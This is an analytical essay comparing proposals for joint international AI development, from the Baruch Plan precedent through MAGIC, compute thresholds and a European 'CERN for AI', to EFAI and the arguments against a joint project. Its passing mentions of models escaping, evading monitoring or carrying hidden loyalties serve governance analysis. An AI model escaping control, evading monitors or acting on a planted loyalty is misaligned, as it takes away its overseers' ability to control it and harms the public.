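In January 1946, the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the US government needed a proposal to take to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee responsible for the proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the committee's consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, as their work is known, appeared in March.

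The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the intentions of the government that owned it. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the uranium mines and own the dangerous plants. Countries could run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Because only the authority could own an enrichment plant, anyone else's would break the rules, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. Similarly, under MAGIC's ban, an inspector who found a large unauthorised training run would not need to know what the model was for.

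The report also considered what would happen if a government seized the plants on its territory. It proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that the others would still have theirs. A seizure would be obvious, and the government responsible would still have to manufacture its bombs while the others prepared to respond. The authority could therefore lose some of its plants without anyone gaining a decisive advantage.

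Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the international authority and added punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto any action against themselves or their allies, so the plan removed the veto over punishing violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working.

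The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons. It also refused to give up its veto. The United States could count on a majority in most UN bodies at the time, so the authority would probably have had a pro-American majority. That majority would have controlled mines and plants on Soviet territory and could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, which could not have blocked the vote without a veto.

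On 30 December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union was expected to veto it in the Security Council. Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor five days before the vote.

*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal for a worldwide AI project, treats the Baruch Plan as its best model and describes it as a near success. The plan won ten of 12 votes, but one of the two missing votes was that of the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to restrain. Stalin might have rejected any version, but the Soviet objection was reasonable, and China could raise it against an AI monopoly whose other members were mostly American allies. However, if China and the United States had vetoes over punishment, either could protect a secret project of its own.

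One way around this is to give each rival a veto over whether training is allowed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, takes this approach in a proposed treaty, described in its *Summary* (2026), that has no monopoly laboratory. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve many smaller ones. A deadlock over approval would stop the training, whereas a deadlock over punishment would let a violator continue. MAGIC could use the same rule inside its own facility.

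### Why a monopoly raises the stakes

When a faction captures one of several competing AI companies, the others still have models that are nearly as good, and governments can use those to resist. A successful ban would remove this protection, because everyone outside MAGIC would be limited to much weaker systems and governments would be monitoring the chips. Most of the people who knew how to build a rival would work for MAGIC. A country that learned of a coup might need years to catch up.

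Honest mistakes would also be harder to catch. If MAGIC wrongly concluded that a model was safe, no independent laboratory could check the result, because none would have a comparable model.

The 1946 planners wanted to spread their monopoly across many sites, while Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single one. They accept that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might produce better research, but think it would sacrifice some security and control. If Singapore hosted the site, it would be unlikely to seize the world's most powerful AI for itself, but it would struggle to stop a great power that tried.

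Spreading data centres among the members would help guard against seizure, though less than spreading enrichment plants would have for uranium. A government that captures one enrichment plant gets only what that plant holds and can make, whereas someone who copies an AI model's weights has the whole model. The other members may also have little warning, since whoever seized a finished model could start using it the same day.

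Supporters of a monopoly argue that a race between rivals is worse, since a developer without competitors can pause without falling behind. The monopolist could also refuse to build especially dangerous applications, and could more easily secure the model weights. Forethought thinks most of the benefit of a joint project comes from combining at least a short-term monopoly with limits on the leading country. But it lists the concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage compared with well-regulated private companies, and says it is not confident that a joint project is better.

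The disagreement is over the relative risks of competition and capture. As a made-up example, suppose four rival developers each have a 5% chance of losing control of a catastrophic model. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A careful monopoly might reduce that to 3%. If capture would be just as bad as an accident, the monopoly is safer only when its chance of capture is below about 16%. The more reckless people expect racing companies to be, the more risk of capture they will accept. In MAGIC's case, nobody can estimate the risk of capture until its designers say who would control the facility.

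The reply also depends on the monopoly being complete. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project led by the United Nations because the coalition is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and can't be deadlocked in the Security Council. It accepts that China is less likely to join a coalition. If China stayed out, the members would have given up their own competing projects but would still be racing China.

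### Can governments find the rivals?

Governments can enforce a monopoly only if they can detect forbidden training runs, and how hard that is depends on the compute threshold above which training is banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposed bans whose thresholds differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Scher's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah's at 10²⁵, and Miotti's and Aguirre's at 10²⁷, although Miotti and Aguirre would regulate training from 10²⁵. MacAskill's draft treaty also sets its threshold at 10²⁷. To train a model above it, members would need the project's permission and would have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

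The number of chips shows what each threshold means in practice. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run lasting 100 days would then need roughly the following:

| Training computation | H100 chips for 100 days | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | Threshold suggested by Hausenloy and colleagues; Scher's ban |
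| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | Al Ramiah's ban |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than this |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | Bans by Miotti and Aguirre; MacAskill's permission rule |

A cluster of 290,000 chips is a huge industrial site with its own power supply. A cluster of 290 fits into a server room.

The Claude figure comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published data on the company's training in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). MacAskill's threshold is at least ten times higher, so a company could have trained most of these models without asking his joint project for permission.

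The disclosure quickly worried people who had hoped to regulate AI by counting computation. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it really bad news for most agreements based on such counts, and noted that the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than treaty designers had assumed.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. His example assumed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5.0, and he guessed that Anthropic's next big training run would need about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If he is right, MacAskill's threshold would cover the next generation of the largest models but none available today. That would be enough only if today's models are not yet dangerous in the wrong hands. Nesov had earlier guessed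 3 × 10²⁶ for a family of Claude models that he now thinks used less than a third of that, so a treaty body could not rely on outsiders' estimates.

Hausenloy and colleagues said that MAGIC should lower its threshold as algorithms improved. Nesov thinks that new techniques in 2026 may have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. If that happened every year, a threshold of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ within five years to stop the same models, and inspectors would be looking for clusters of around 1,200 chips. The planners of 1946 did not face a comparable problem, because new techniques do not cut the uranium needed for a bomb to a third each year.

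Governments could measure something other than computation. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

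Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a much worse score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring other safety problems.

Kaplan would combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to each laboratory's internal work. These measures are probably a better guide to danger than any count of operations, but they are hard to use for enforcing a monopoly. A government can count chips before a training run begins, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and MAGIC was supposed to avoid that delay. The evaluators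 would also miss any secret rival, because they would see only the laboratories that admitted them.

Counting chips therefore remains necessary, and the tools for it are immature. The MAGIC proposal argues that members would need no new monitoring at home because cloud companies already track how much their customers use. This tracking doesn't cover a company that trains models in its own data centres, or a government that hides a project from its treaty partners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, neither of which is ready for governments to rely on.

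## A laboratory shared by Europe or by mid-sized powers

MacAskill's coalition would give the smaller allies a minority of the votes, and MAGIC would forbid them to build frontier AI outside its facility. In other proposals, countries besides the United States and China would build a shared laboratory of their own. Most of these plans centre on Europe, with partners such as Canada, Britain and Switzerland.

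*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for pooling resources. Its 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI. The paper argues that "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone, have to choose between dependency and weakness.

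If a country depends on American or Chinese AI, its suppliers could copy its sensitive data, cut off the service, keep the best models for themselves or build their own values into the models they sell. A private firm that dislikes its supplier can look for another, but citizens can't opt out of a tax office or public health service that runs on foreign AI. A country that avoids foreign AI escapes these problems but falls behind in productivity, science and military power, and the gap widens if AI speeds up the development of better AI.

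Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Even if the world avoids AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, they expect the wealth and strategic leverage from powerful AI to concentrate outside Europe by default. Europe would then risk having "no meaningful control" over how the technology affects its citizens.

A cheaper option is to use open models, whose developers publish the weights. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences can restrict how these models are used, as Meta's Llama licence does by prohibiting most military applications. This objection is fairly weak, because a government that has downloaded the weights can keep running them even if the developer objects. Their stronger objection is that, as models become more dangerous, security agencies in the United States and China will probably press developers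 to stop publishing the best ones.

### Can they afford it?

The economic argument for sharing a laboratory is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, which makes training a natural expense to split. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $480 million, and that this cost will rise 2.4-fold a year, to $6.6 billion in 2028. They expect the cost of the leading computing cluster to rise from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion over the same period. A leading developer may need several such runs and clusters. The projections also depend heavily on the growth rate. In its *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that development costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate,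 the most expensive run would cost more than $20 billion in 2028.

Computing power is also very unevenly distributed. Abecassis and colleagues report that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025, the clusters in their data had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

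Even the smallest of those figures is enough for a serious training run. On the assumptions in the previous section's table, 79,000 H100s could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, well above the 10²⁶ that most Claude models of 2026 stayed under. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost around $140 million, which several European governments could each afford on their own.

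The final training run is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Developers also spend heavily on experiments and failed attempts, and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a new laboratory could spend as much as Anthropic on a final run and still get a much worse model.

For this reason, the plan depends on recruiting people who know how to do the work. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from or worked in a country other than the United States and China. They hope a well-funded public project could "call home" many of these people. But the count includes anyone born in, say, France who has spent their career in California, and it doesn't measure who would move. Citation counts also reflect published research, whereas the missing knowledge is largely unpublished.

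Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that these plans depend on continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. The laboratory would end its members' reliance on American models but not on American hardware. ASML's chipmaking machines give Europe some leverage in return.

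Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the partnership could take a different approach from the American companies by sharing the early, expensive stage of training and pursuing new methods in areas that depend less on scale, such as reasoning. It could also specialise in reliable systems for hospitals, governments and other customers that can't tolerate mistakes. Even if it never reached the frontier, it would leave its members with trained staff, better data and more computers. But by the Blueprint's own argument, only a frontier model would free them from having to choose between dependency and weakness.

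### Would another centre of power be a check?

Supporters also hope that a third centre of AI development would restrain the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to prevent either country from setting the rules alone. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the world needs "multiple centers of innovation" to keep AI aligned with democratic values.

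A shared laboratory would provide the outside check that a complete monopoly removes. If somebody seized the American project, other governments would still have a capable model, the people who built it and the computers to run it.

How good the second model must be depends on what its owners need it for. A model a year behind the frontier could keep public services running after a foreign supplier cut them off. Its developers could also judge whether an American company's safety claims were plausible, because they would have met the same problems. Resisting an attack would be much harder, because the defenders would need a model nearly as capable as the attacker's, enough chips to run many copies, and legal permission to use it for military purposes.

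A lag that is harmless now could become decisive if AI research sped up. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, roughly what Nesov suggested for 2026, the leader's methods are about 1.7 times as efficient as those of a laboratory six months behind. If AI made research ten times faster, six months would contain five years of progress at the old rate, and the gap would be 3⁵, or about 240-fold. These numbers are only illustrative, but a second centre seems least reliable as a check in the scenario that MacAskill and Hadshar fear most, where one project races from AGI to superintelligence.

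Abecassis and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue against countries' plans to copy the leaders cheaply. They expect the leaders to pull further ahead once AI can match top researchers. Their own partnership would also fall further behind if it had not caught up by then.

A new laboratory would also add a place from which a dangerous model could escape or a spy could steal one. Supporters reply that this laboratory would be more careful than its rivals because it would have no shareholders demanding a quick release. They also expect it to compete for researchers by offering them the chance to work responsibly, which might push other developers to improve. This is plausible if the laboratory isn't in a hurry, but governments that founded it because they feared falling behind could put as much pressure on it to move quickly as investors would.

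More modestly, the laboratory would help its members get better terms in a coalition like MacAskill's by giving them a credible threat of a rival system, which Europe lacked in the Intelsat talks. It would only need to be good enough that Washington preferred to have it inside the coalition. MAGIC's supporters, by contrast, would have to persuade the laboratory's members to close it.

### How CERN is governed

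The Blueprint leaves open who would run the partnership. Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions, with member states overseeing leaders who have day-to-day autonomy. They don't list the members, propose a voting rule, choose a host or explain what happens when a country leaves. Some vagueness is understandable in a short memo meant to persuade governments to start talking. But the Blueprint also leaves the founders to decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or publish them, and that decision alone could determine how easy the partnership is to capture.

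CERN, which they mention as a precedent, has much more specific rules. These rules come from a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). It took effect in 1954, and the members amended it in 1971. A Council sets policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget. Each country can send two delegates but has only one vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the countries voting, and the budget needs two-thirds of them. The Council needs two-thirds of all member states to approve a new programme, to set the scale of contributions, and to appoint or dismiss the director-general who runs a laboratory. An absent country therefore counts as a vote against in these votes. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, and every member must accept treaty amendments in writing.

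The members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over the three latest years with available statistics. The Council reviews the scale of contributions every three years. It can cap any country's share of a programme's cost and reduce poorer members' contributions. A country normally loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owed for the current year and the year before. Paying more never brings extra votes, so a country that paid a fifth of the budget would have the same vote as one that paid a hundredth.

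The treaty also bars the director-general and employees from taking instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them.

### What an AI laboratory could borrow

CERN's rules on contributions and staff would transfer fairly easily to an AI laboratory. Public money from many countries would make the laboratory less dependent on any one investor. A director whom two-thirds of the members can dismiss has a reason to listen to all of them. CERN's ban on staff taking instructions from governments would be especially valuable in an AI laboratory, where one engineer might be able to copy the weights or build a hidden loyalty into the model. But the ban would be much harder to enforce than at CERN, because governments would have far more reason to break it.

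One vote per country is more difficult. It stops a large member from running the project, but a government that provides most of the chips is unlikely to accept the same influence as Luxembourg. Requiring unanimity for amendments would also cause trouble. CERN can wait years to change its treaty, but an AI laboratory may need new security rules within months of a breakthrough, and one member could block them.

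CERN's treaty also requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, which clashes with the purpose of a frontier AI laboratory. Publishing a paper about a new particle is safe, but publishing the weights of a powerful model would let criminals and hostile governments run it. Keeping results secret would prevent this, but it would also remove one of the main ways that outsiders can check what a laboratory like CERN does.

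CERN must also have "no concern with work for military requirements", whereas Abecassis and colleagues count stronger military capabilities among the benefits of their partnership. A model that the members used for collective defence would break CERN's rule. A laboratory that kept the rule could still do valuable research, but it couldn't provide the military resistance that makes a second centre a strong check.

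Another difference is that CERN does not sell its research results, while a frontier model could earn enormous sums. Members would have to agree who owned the model and which companies could use it, and their own companies would lobby them over licences. CERN's treaty is of little help here because its founders were sharing costs, not profits.

### The Centre for Future Generations' design

Petropoulos and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations tried to adapt the model. Their "CERN for AI" would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be EU countries, others in the European Economic Area, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They estimate that it would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

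A Member Representative Board would have final control. Each country would nominate one political representative, subject to approval by a supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because they think AI has become so political that a board which only looked neutral would encourage governments to influence it covertly.

The board would appoint and replace the executive director, set the terms of membership, and approve major decisions to build or distribute larger models. Each country's votes could depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have an additional seat to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues give no weights or threshold, so readers cannot calculate which countries could force a decision through or block it, including whether France and Germany together would have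 a veto.

Two boards of independent experts would help the politicians understand the work:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose. It would audit strategic decisions, publish parts of the results without interference from management, and advise on which research programmes to start. Its members would propose their own successors, whom the member states would have to approve.
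- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on when to build larger models and who should receive them. It would help management write the safety and security rules, then audit how well the laboratory followed them.

The executive director would run everything else and report to the member states every quarter. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments would otherwise steer money towards their own industries or slow researchers with paperwork. They compare this arrangement to that of the European Space Agency, where a council oversees strategy and a director general manages operations.

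This separation makes sense for ordinary research, but it gives the director a lot of power over a dangerous model. The director could dismiss the head of security, who would share responsibility for enforcing the safety rules. The Scaling and Deployment Board might notice a problem because it is independent of the director, but it could only advise. Between quarterly reports, a director who wanted to hide something would mainly need to deceive or intimidate one small group of experts.

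The proposal has an unusual provision for changing its own rules. The Mission Alignment Board would write a Responsible Governance Plan setting out what extra checks to introduce once AI reached certain abilities. Politicians would agree to these checks before a crisis instead of inventing them under pressure. However, Petropoulos and colleagues are inconsistent about who must approve the plan. In one place they require the consent of both the member states and the executive director, and in another they leave final approval to the member states. The second version is safer because the first would let the director veto closer supervision.

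Petropoulos and colleagues would require the member states to serve the citizens of all participating countries, but they propose no formal external overseer for the states and no court or other body to enforce this duty. The design therefore protects better against a rogue director or one greedy member than against a majority of governments that agree to misuse the AI.

The laboratory would control the weights more tightly as models grew more capable. It would publish its early models and license riskier ones to qualified companies, which would pay to receive the weights. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers use the system remotely. Licensing is the most worrying stage, since every licensed company would have a copy that somebody could steal, and the laboratory couldn't take the copies back if it later discovered a danger.

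### An EU body or a treaty

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend that the laboratory take the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They commissioned the advocacy group The Good Lobby to compare six existing institutions, including CERN. The group found that a Joint Undertaking could accept public and private money, sell products, pay competitive salaries and admit countries outside the EU.

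The main advantage of a Joint Undertaking over a new treaty is speed. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work only ten months after it was proposed. But it has had trouble hiring, with 36 employees by the end of 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues blame its difficulties partly on unclear governance.

The choice also affects who can change the rules. EU governments create a Joint Undertaking through a regulation and can later amend it. Britain, Switzerland and Canada might have seats on the laboratory's board but would have no vote on that regulation. Under CERN's treaty, by contrast, any member can veto an amendment. The EU form is therefore quicker to set up and easier to update, but gives weaker protection to members outside the EU.

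### The European Future AI Initiative

In Paris on 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

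Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that EFAI will be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, with operations expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is intended to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

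EFAI is probably a renamed version of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Both are public-private non-profits with the same main sponsors and an interest in world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the earlier plan had won the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March. In February, its funding, location and leadership were still undecided, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If the two are the same project, it launched about eight months late, even though only a few governments were in charge.

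The budget is small by frontier standards. Private commitments average €160 million a year, compared with at least €10 billion a year in Petropoulos and colleagues' plan. Public computing time adds a good deal to the private funding. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million chip-hours a year, but this figure needs confirmation because AI agents write the site's articles and no human checks them before publication.

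If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running all year. H100s would perform around 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, under the same assumptions as before. EFAI could use half of a year's computing on one large model and still have time for experiments, but it couldn't run several frontier-sized projects at once. It seems better suited to its stated purpose of testing new kinds of AI than to matching the American companies by using their methods.

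EFAI does not appear to have published its statutes, the membership of its board or its voting rules. That is not unusual for a project announced a few days ago, but it means that most of its safeguards are unknown:

| Safeguard | CERN | EFAI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rules | One vote per country; two-thirds of all members for the biggest decisions | Not known |
| Membership rules | Existing members must admit a new one unanimously | Seven founding countries, all in the EU; rules for newcomers not known |
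| Withdrawal rights | Members commit to at least seven years of funding | Private commitments cover five years; rules for countries not known |
| Physical control | Agreements with host states; no model weights to protect | Governments supply computing time; holder of the weights not known |
| Transparency | Must make results available and publish annual reports and audited accounts | Promises open research; publication and audit duties not known |

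The seven-year figure for CERN comes from Petropoulos and colleagues. They consider long commitments essential for an AI laboratory too, because its chips would last only about four years and it would constantly need new money.

The role of private funders is the largest known difference between the two institutions. Governments pay for CERN and hold all the votes. At $2 a chip-hour, EFAI's public computing time would be worth about $200 million a year, roughly as much as the private commitments. Companies that provide half the resources may expect seats on the board or early access to the results. Petropoulos and colleagues would limit private companies to an advisory role to prevent this kind of influence.

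Strict rules for the laboratory might not cover the technology and companies that come out of it. The earlier plan was to turn successful research into new companies, and the Centre for Future Generations approved of handing projects over once "private capital can take over". A spin-off would answer to its investors unless its licence required otherwise. An American company could buy a spin-off that had developed a powerful model, and the governments that had paid for the research would again depend on a foreign supplier. EFAI's members could guard against this by keeping a veto over the sale of sensitive technology, which would be easier to arrange before the first spin-off has shareholders.

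## The case against a joint project

The proposals for MacAskill's coalition, MAGIC and the European laboratories differ on who should belong and who should be in charge, but in all three, governments would build advanced AI together. Many people who worry about misaligned AI and concentrated power think this is a mistake. Some would rather regulate several competing companies than create one very powerful project. Others want governments to agree on a treaty about what nobody may build before they put effort into a joint laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would keep AI in private companies and let people all over the world buy shares in them.

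### Slow to create and easy to capture

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at older treaties to judge whether one organisation should govern AI worldwide. They were considering rule-making bodies rather than laboratories, but a joint project would need the same kind of agreement among governments.

International agreements take longer to negotiate as more countries join and more is at stake. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Cihon and colleagues add that talks about a new technology tend to be hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than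 governments. Both conditions hold for AI.

A coalition of nine countries would avoid some of this delay, as Intelsat did by keeping its first negotiations small. The harder problem may come after the project is set up. Cihon and colleagues call central institutions "brittle" because the features that make them strong also make them hard to repair. Lobbyists have only one organisation to win over, and even the World Health Organization came under undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Governments might refuse to fund a better AI project if a flagship one failed in public, and a project that survived without achieving much could hinder better efforts.

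Spreading authority among many bodies doesn't prevent capture either, because powerful countries can afford to send people to every meeting and poorer ones can't. Separate bodies also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

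Any central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left twice. MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the equity, which is a similar concession.

Cihon and colleagues think a centralised body could be better or worse than a patchwork, depending on its design. They recommend expiry dates and regular renegotiation, which MacAskill's draft treaty partly provides. Their historical cases are a good reason to expect delays and compromises, but none involves an institution that could use its own product to overpower its members.

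### One project or several companies

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) addresses that danger more directly. It compares a single Western project with several regulated ones and tentatively concludes that merging the projects is "probably net bad" because of the risk of concentrated power, though it calls the question very unclear.

A joint project would remove the competitors best able to notice a hidden loyalty in its models. It would have less commercial reason to sell its most capable systems, which would leave everyone else with weaker AI. It would also be closer to the American government than any one of several companies could be, because the president's limited time would not be split among them.

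The project's founders could write limits into its rules, such as a requirement to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought doubts that such limits would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. Unlike a company that has to keep selling good products to survive against competitors, a monopoly can change its policy of selling them.

The benefits of merging may also be smaller than they look. Companies in a race have reasons to neglect safety, but they also examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. And a single Western project might prompt China to combine its own developers and try harder to steal the model weights.

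Security is probably the weakest part of this case. If three companies have equally capable models, a thief only has to break into the least secure one, and employees at any of the three might leak something. Forethought thinks the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, but admits to having no special expertise in security. Forethought's conclusion also depends on its estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. As with MAGIC, a higher estimate would justify accepting more risk of capture.

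Supporters of a joint project can best reply that this argument applies mainly to a project tied to one government. If several governments had to approve the project's major decisions, the American president would no longer be its only political overseer. The strength of that reply depends on how well voting rules and physical controls would enable the other governments to block decisions they reject.

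Private development does not guarantee that power stays dispersed, either. A company that moved quickly from AGI to superintelligence could become as hard to check as a joint project's board. It might give power back to others, such as by publishing its models, but as Forethought points out, that would be the company's choice. Antitrust law and rival companies may be too slow to constrain a company that gains a large lead within months.

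Forethought has published conclusions on both sides, since MacAskill's 2026 plan tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. According to the 2024 analysis, the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters more than the choice between them. Both arrangements also rely on a competent American government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies.

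Some arrangements fall between a single project and fully independent companies. Forethought suggests a central project limited to the expensive first stage of training and to safety testing. It would have to share models close to the best available with private companies, which would finish them and compete for customers. Another option is to keep the companies separate but require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Both arrangements would limit how far one organisation could get ahead. But they would also give more organisations access to dangerous models, so they make more sense if dictatorship is a greater concern than theft.

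### Red lines and inspectors first

Some AI safety campaigners argue that a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. They want governments to agree on red lines, meaning AI systems or uses that every country would forbid, and then create an inspection agency. Their model for the agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

They argue that the version of the laboratory governments might build would do little for safety. It would start two or three generations behind the leading companies, which would carry on as before. A joint laboratory could make a large difference if those companies paused and merged their work into it, but their chief executives are fierce rivals. Even a company well behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, would probably resist being absorbed. Setting up a new agency is much easier than merging existing companies.

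The argument rests on two premises. The first is that AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. The second is that catastrophic risks may be only months or years away, so governments should stop the most dangerous work before they do anything else.

The premise about research is only partly convincing, because Britain's AI Security Institute found limits in current safety methods. A ban would allow more time, but somebody would still have to use it to develop better methods. Urgency is as much an argument against a slow treaty as against a slow laboratory. A red-lines agreement that took as long as the Kyoto Protocol would come into force in 2037.

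The campaigners can reply that companies and governments have already shown some support for limits on AI. In Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to define the level of risk at which a model would become intolerable. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. At the India AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a body like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with enforcement. President Trump has signed an executive order under which the National Security Agency defines a threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. But the Seoul promises were voluntary, and the NSA's threshold is classified, so other countries can't tell whether American companies respect it.

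The historical evidence is mixed on whether red lines should come before institutions. Countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and the agency that enforces it opened in 1997. But the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could therefore set up an AI inspectorate before agreeing on everything it should enforce.

Inspection has also failed to stop determined governments. The legal-affairs website Lawfare examined how the nuclear and chemical inspectorates dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and found that plans for an AI inspectorate have to account for the problems those bodies met. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but international investigators later concluded that its government had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

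Even inspectors with good access may not prevent a conflict. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although the IAEA had been inspecting them. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage sees value in an agency that would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them, but he concludes from Iran that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. An agency can report what a country is doing, but other governments still decide whether to believe the report and how to respond.

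Supporters of a joint laboratory can add that it would help the inspectors. The British think tank Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange access to several companies' most advanced systems, letting researchers compare their safety in ways no single company could. It also notes that CERN's intergovernmental status, with its legal immunities and direct government funding, helps insulate it from political pressure. This independence is useful for a laboratory that only tests models, but if the laboratory owned a frontier model, the same immunities would make it harder for a national court to hold it to account.

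The argument for putting inspection first is therefore strongest against another catch-up laboratory and weaker against a modest one that studies safety and trains inspectors. Governments could set up a modest laboratory alongside an inspection agency. Hassabis has supported both a CERN and an IAEA for AI. The laboratory and the agency would still compete for money and the attention of national leaders. The campaigners are right that a laboratory is the more attractive use of both, because a government can open one without telling any company to stop.

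### How open global investment would work

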